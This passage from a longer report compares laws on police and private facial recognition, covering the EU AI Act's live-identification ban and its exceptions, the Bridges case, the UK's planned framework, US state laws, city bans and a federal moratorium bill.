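The exemption isn't law yet. The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position includes new safeguards for biometric verification, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has a position too. In December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported that Parliament had paused its talks because of disagreements within its largest group, the European People's Party (*Digital Omnibus*).

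### A well-protected watchlist is still a watchlist

Eurosmart (2026), the European association of the digital security industry, argues that the EU should extend the exemption to identification if no single organisation can control or read the stored biometric data during the search. It says the data would then be as well protected as in verification.

This may be true of theft. If two companies each held half of a key, a thief would have to break into both. But protecting the stored data doesn't change what the search does. Suppose a shop compares every visitor with an encrypted watchlist, and neither the shop nor its supplier can read the templates. The system still has to alert the staff when it finds a match. Bea would still be scanned without her consent, and if the system mistook her for a thief, a guard would follow her around the shop.

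The designs that the EDPB accepted can't run a watchlist, because they work only when the person supplies a template or a key, for example by showing a QR code. An operator looking for people who don't want to be found, such as banned shoplifters, needs templates that it can search without their cooperation.

Encryption could make a watchlist harder to supervise. A regulator checking whether a shop has listed children, or people who merely complained, has to find out whose faces are on the list. If nobody can read the templates, the regulator has to rely on the names and reasons the shop recorded beside them.

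## What do laws on police and public-space use allow and forbid?

The law has to determine whom the police may put on a watchlist and when they may search, because even a well-designed system that protects the watchlist's templates doesn't set those limits. Legislators and judges have tried bans with exceptions, demands for clearer police policies, court orders, lists of serious crimes, and moratoriums.

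Two familiar police tasks show how much these rules differ. In one, officers scan a busy street for wanted people. In the other, a detective uses a frame from the bar's camera to try to identify whoever stole a wallet in the concert hall.

### The EU's ban on live recognition

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(h) of the EU's AI Act has banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. Such systems compare people with a database from a distance as a camera films them, without their active involvement. The ban doesn't cover one-to-one verification, or border checkpoints, which the Act doesn't treat as publicly accessible.

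The ban was a compromise. A majority in the European Parliament had voted to forbid live recognition completely, while national governments wanted more room for the police, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. The final text has three exceptions, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes as narrow. Police may use live recognition if it is strictly necessary to:

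- search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to somebody's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- find or identify a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years

Ordinary theft isn't among the 16 offences, so police in Paris couldn't put the wallet thief on a live watchlist. They also couldn't copy the London lists, which include people wanted for lesser crimes and people who are only subject to court orders.

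Zulehner (2024) argues that the ban is less strict than it looks because its scope is limited and its exemptions are broad. The exemptions partly support this argument, since they limit whom police may search for but not how many faces they may scan.

### What police need before they switch on a camera

Police in an EU country can't rely on the three exceptions until that country has passed a law that allows them and sets detailed rules. Each country may allow all the uses the Act permits, some of them, or none.

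Once such a law exists, a police force has to assess how the system would affect people's fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. Article 5(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, then requires each use to be approved by a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. National law must limit the time, place and people involved, according to the guide *Prohibited AI Practices*.

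In an emergency, police can start scanning before they have approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the results, according to DATUREX (2024), a German data protection consultancy that republishes the Act's explanatory notes. The same note says nobody should make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based on a match alone.

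This is a much stronger check than in London, where the Metropolitan Police chooses both the list and the location. But the Act doesn't set a maximum area or duration. Looking for a suspect across a city for a month would expose far more people than looking for her in one station for an afternoon, so the strength of the check depends a lot on how closely judges question the police.

### Stored images get looser rules

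A detective who searches for a face from video taken in a bar is running a retrospective search, which the AI Act treats as high-risk but doesn't ban. Article 26(10), reproduced by the legal website SpringLex (2024), requires police to request approval before they search for a suspect or convict, or within 48 hours. The crime doesn't have to be serious, and approval can come from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review, even if that authority isn't independent.

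The detective probably wouldn't need approval. Article 26(10) exempts the first identification of a possible suspect "based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence". A picture of the theft fits this description well. Police would need approval mainly at the next stage, when they know who the suspect is and want to find her in other footage.

The exception for first identifications has a practical purpose. British police, for example, run hundreds of retrospective searches a day, and courts could hardly examine each one. But this is also the stage at which police may start investigating an innocent person who looks like the suspect. The search that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit would have counted as a first identification.

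Police might also try to avoid the live ban by recording a crowd and searching the video the next day. The Act treats a short delay as live use, so delaying the search by a few minutes wouldn't avoid the ban. According to DATUREX, the Act's explanatory notes add that retrospective searches should be limited to particular people, places and times, and shouldn't become "indiscriminate surveillance" or a way around the ban. These notes guide judges but don't create duties of their own.

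Even these looser rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them in July by amending the AI Act, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready and companies found compliance harder than expected. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for this group of high-risk systems, 16 months later than planned. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the group includes biometrics and says some systems will get a further grace period.

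The delay doesn't affect the ban on live searches. Until the new rules apply, an older EU directive lets police process biometric data only where strictly necessary, and each country can add its own limits. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide for campaigners, points out that governments could ban retrospective police searches completely and extend the ban to private companies.

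### Why South Wales Police lost in 2020

Britain had no law written for police facial recognition, so its judges applied older laws on human rights, data protection and equality. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said South Wales Police had scanned him twice in Cardiff, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair the following March. He wasn't on a watchlist. He sued, lost in 2019, and won on appeal in August 2020 in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*.

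The main problem was that the force left too much to its officers' discretion. Police may interfere with a person's private life only "in accordance with the law", which means under rules clear enough to restrain them. The Court of Appeal found that the rules didn't properly settle who could go on a watchlist or where officers could place the cameras. For example, the force could put people on a watchlist simply because it wanted intelligence about them.

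The judges also found that the force had assessed the privacy risks wrongly and had never done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges had some sympathy with that, but held that the police still had to satisfy themselves that the software was fair.

Bridges lost one important argument, that the scanning was disproportionate. The judges held that its effect on him was very small, and that a very small effect doesn't become serious because thousands of other people experience it too. This is nearly the opposite of Selinger and Hartzog's view that facial surveillance damages an interest people share. If courts consider the effect on one passer-by at a time, they will hardly ever find it serious enough to stop the scanning.

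The ruling allowed police to continue using live facial recognition once they had written narrower policies. The Metropolitan Police has since successfully defended its own use in a judicial review. A court can require a police force to have clear rules, but it can't write national ones as Parliament can.

### The British plan of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the government said it would pass such a law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and a single oversight body to replace several others. The rules would cover law enforcement and some safeguarding work in England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

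Under the plan, police use must be "intelligence led and proportionate". The Home Office says this means using the technology only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area. If that means any wanted people, the test is weak, because almost any busy town centre would pass. Even in Norwich, where matches are rare, police could reasonably have believed that someone on their list might walk past. The test would be much stricter if officers needed information about a particular person and a particular day.

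The plan would also require independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, which would turn part of the Bridges ruling into a general duty. But the results of such tests depend on the settings, and the National Physical Laboratory's findings on live software changed with the size of the watchlist. If the law doesn't also require police to use the tested settings, software could pass the test and still treat people unfairly in the street.

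The new watchdog would advise on standards, monitor compliance and take enforcement action. In extreme cases it could ask a court for an injunction to stop a police force from using the technology. Police would have to follow a statutory code of practice, and a separate code would cover shops and other businesses that use facial recognition against crime.

None of this is law yet. The government plans to put the rules in a Police Reform Bill, which it had not laid before Parliament by 17 November. It had promised to respond to its consultation within 12 weeks but took nearly 38. Meanwhile, it has spent £11 million on tripling the number of live recognition vans.

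### What critics want from the bill

In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police biometrics and public cameras, supports the plan but asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, who will make businesses comply, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. He also expects police to add face recognition to drones and body-worn cameras. Rules written for cameras on parked vans might not suit a camera that moves with an officer all day.

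The legal charity JUSTICE (2026) wants someone outside the police to approve live facial recognition before officers use it. This would catch a bad watchlist before they scanned anyone, whereas an injunction would come only after a force had broken the rules, and perhaps after many people had complained.

JUSTICE also says police should search passport photographs only as a last resort. The bill's rule on these searches may matter more than its rules on cameras, because passport photographs would let police identify most people in the country, not only those they have arrested.

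Civil liberties groups disagree about whether Britain should copy the EU. Liberty's response to the Home Office consultation recommends a model inspired by the EU's AI Act. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* advises against this and calls the Act's safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable". Both groups are partly right, because the EU's rules for live recognition are considerably stricter than the British plan, but under its rule for stored images, most searches by British detectives would not need outside approval.

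In *Two cameras, two rules*, Page argues that police and private companies should meet consistent standards when they use live face recognition in public. Someone walking from the street into a shop may not notice that different rules apply. The promised code for businesses could reduce this difference, but only if somebody enforces it.

### Court orders and serious crimes in three American states

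The United States has no general federal law on police face searches, but several states limit them.

A 2020 Washington State law requires state and local agencies to get a warrant before they use facial recognition to identify people in real time or track somebody's movements, except in emergencies and some searches for missing people. Police would struggle to get a warrant for a watchlist of hundreds of names, because they would normally need evidence about each person. But the law doesn't require a warrant to try once to recognise somebody in a stored picture, so a detective with a picture of a wallet thief could search for a match straight away.

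A Massachusetts reform, also from 2020, requires police to get a court order for that kind of search, except in emergencies or to identify someone who has died. They send the search request to the state police, the vehicle registry or the FBI. The order is easier to get than an ordinary search warrant because police only have to show reasonable grounds to believe the result would be relevant to a criminal investigation. The frame from the bar would probably meet that standard.

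Maine went further in 2021 with a law that bars public officials from using face recognition, apart from a few exceptions. To identify a suspect, police need probable cause to believe that the unknown person in the picture committed a serious crime, which mostly means one punishable by at least a year in prison. The detective would have little trouble establishing probable cause, since the video shows the theft. But if the wallet held only a few dollars, the crime probably wouldn't be serious enough.

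Requiring a court order protects well against searches unrelated to an investigation, such as an officer looking up a former partner, but does little to prevent a mistaken match in a genuine one. The Michigan police who searched for the watch thief were investigating a real crime and had a real picture, so a judge in Massachusetts would probably have approved the search, and Williams's photograph would still have come up.

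Maine and Washington also say that a match can't justify an arrest by itself. This would help somebody in Williams's position only if police then looked for proper evidence, because a careless detective could still rely on a photo line-up, as happened to Williams. The Detroit settlement forbids this, but it applies only to that city's police.

### Cities that banned it

In 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban government use of facial recognition, and Oakland, Boston and others followed (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 by also banning private companies from using it in places open to the public.

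Portland's ban on private use has no general exception for consent. The concert hall couldn't scan its members in Portland even if they had all signed a form, and anyone harmed by a violation could sue for at least $1,000 per day. The ban protects Bea, who never signed anything, but it also stops Ana from choosing a quicker way in.

Mills lists New Orleans among the cities with bans, but in 2022 the council loosened its 2020 ban so that police could request face recognition searches in violent crime cases. In 2025 The Washington Post reported that a private camera network had been sending local officers live face recognition alerts for about two years, so police received matches without running the software themselves. A ban that covers only the police's own software therefore needs a second rule against accepting matches from others.

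A city's limits on face scanning also don't bind federal agents. Portland can't stop an immigration agent from using Mobile Fortify in the city, even though it can stop its own police from scanning faces.

### A moratorium on federal use

On 25 September 2026, five Democratic members of Congress reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would bar federal agencies from identifying people by their faces, voices, gait or other permanent characteristics. IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) reports that only a later act of Congress could lift the ban. Kimery's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026) adds that this act would have to authorise biometric systems explicitly.

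The bill would stop agents from using Mobile Fortify. As IANS describes the bill, it would probably also stop the face search at airport departure gates, because that software identifies passengers too. Courts couldn't admit information that agencies had collected in violation of the ban. People could sue over unlawful use of their data, and state attorneys general could enforce the law.

Congress can't simply order a state to ban facial recognition by its own police. The bill would instead make certain federal grants, including some for law enforcement, depend on states and cities adopting similar moratoriums. A state could still allow the searches if it gave up those grants.

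The sponsors say that Black, Brown and Asian people can be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be wrongly identified. According to Mills, the figure comes from a 2019 NIST study, in which the gap in false matches ranged from 10 to 100 times depending on the algorithm. The 100-times figure describes the worst software of that time, and the argument gets weaker as the software improves. The sponsors also object that agencies use the technology against protesters and immigrants. That objection would apply just as much to software that never made a mistake.

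Gikay's objection that pauses prevent police from gathering evidence is also relevant to this bill. The bill has no end date, so it would work more like a ban than a pause for research. Congress could still authorise a limited trial with a proper comparison, but both houses would have to approve it.

The bill is unlikely to become law soon. When Fortune (2020) reported on the first version, it was unclear whether enough members would support it. The sponsors reintroduced it in March 2023, according to the Office of Ayanna Pressley's *Pressley, Jayapal, Markey, Merkley Lead Colleagues on Bill to Ban Government Use* (2023). If Congress doesn't pass the latest version before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

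A narrower bill from February 2026 would apply only to ICE and CBP. According to the Office of Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), the bill would also require the two agencies to delete the data they have collected for biometric identification. If it banned use without requiring deletion, a large gallery would remain available to a later government.

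### Verification, clustering and private searches

Most of these laws concentrate on identification by public bodies. Leaving out verification is usually sensible, because the person being checked takes part.

Clustering is a more serious omission. The AI Act defines biometric identification as comparing somebody with a database to establish who they are. Suppose police sort a month of street video into groups of similar faces without comparing them with any database. One group might show an unnamed woman visiting a clinic every Tuesday. The sorting may not count as biometric identification until an officer attaches a name, and by then police already have a record of her movements.

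Washington State's law is the clearest exception. It requires a warrant for persistent tracking, even if nobody knows the person's name. Tracking counts as persistent once an agency has kept the person's face template for more than 48 hours.

Private searches mostly fall under the privacy laws that apply to other businesses. In the EU, this means the GDPR. According to DATUREX, national regulators have already used it to prohibit some remote identification outside law enforcement. The AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping also covers private companies, but it restricts how they build a database, not who may search it.

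| Rule | Who it binds | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU live ban | Police in the EU | Identifying people in public in real time | Courts or independent authorities, and regulators | Excludes verification and private searches, and probably clustering |
| EU rule on stored images, from December 2027 | Police in the EU | Searching for a suspect or convict | Courts or administrative authorities | No approval for a first identification; excludes verification and private searches, and probably clustering |
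| Bridges ruling | Police in England and Wales | Live recognition under vague rules | Courts, if somebody sues | Lets police write their own policies; didn't deal with clustering or private searches |
| British plan, not yet law | Police and other public bodies in England and Wales | Biometric use for law enforcement or some safeguarding | New watchdog, through the courts if necessary | Weak test for live use; unclear on clustering and on enforcement against businesses |
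| Washington State | State and local agencies | Live identification or tracking, including unnamed tracking | Judges | No warrant for a single search; excludes private searches |
| Massachusetts | Police in the state | A search to identify somebody | Judges | Orders are easy to get; excludes private searches |
| Maine | State and local officials | Almost any face recognition | Courts | Excludes private searches and federal agents |
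| Portland, Oregon | City agencies and businesses | Face recognition, including most verification | People who sue, for example | Can't bind federal agents |
| Federal moratorium bill, not yet law | Federal agencies, and states through grants | Biometric identification | People who sue and state attorneys general | Excludes private searches; unclear on verification and clustering |
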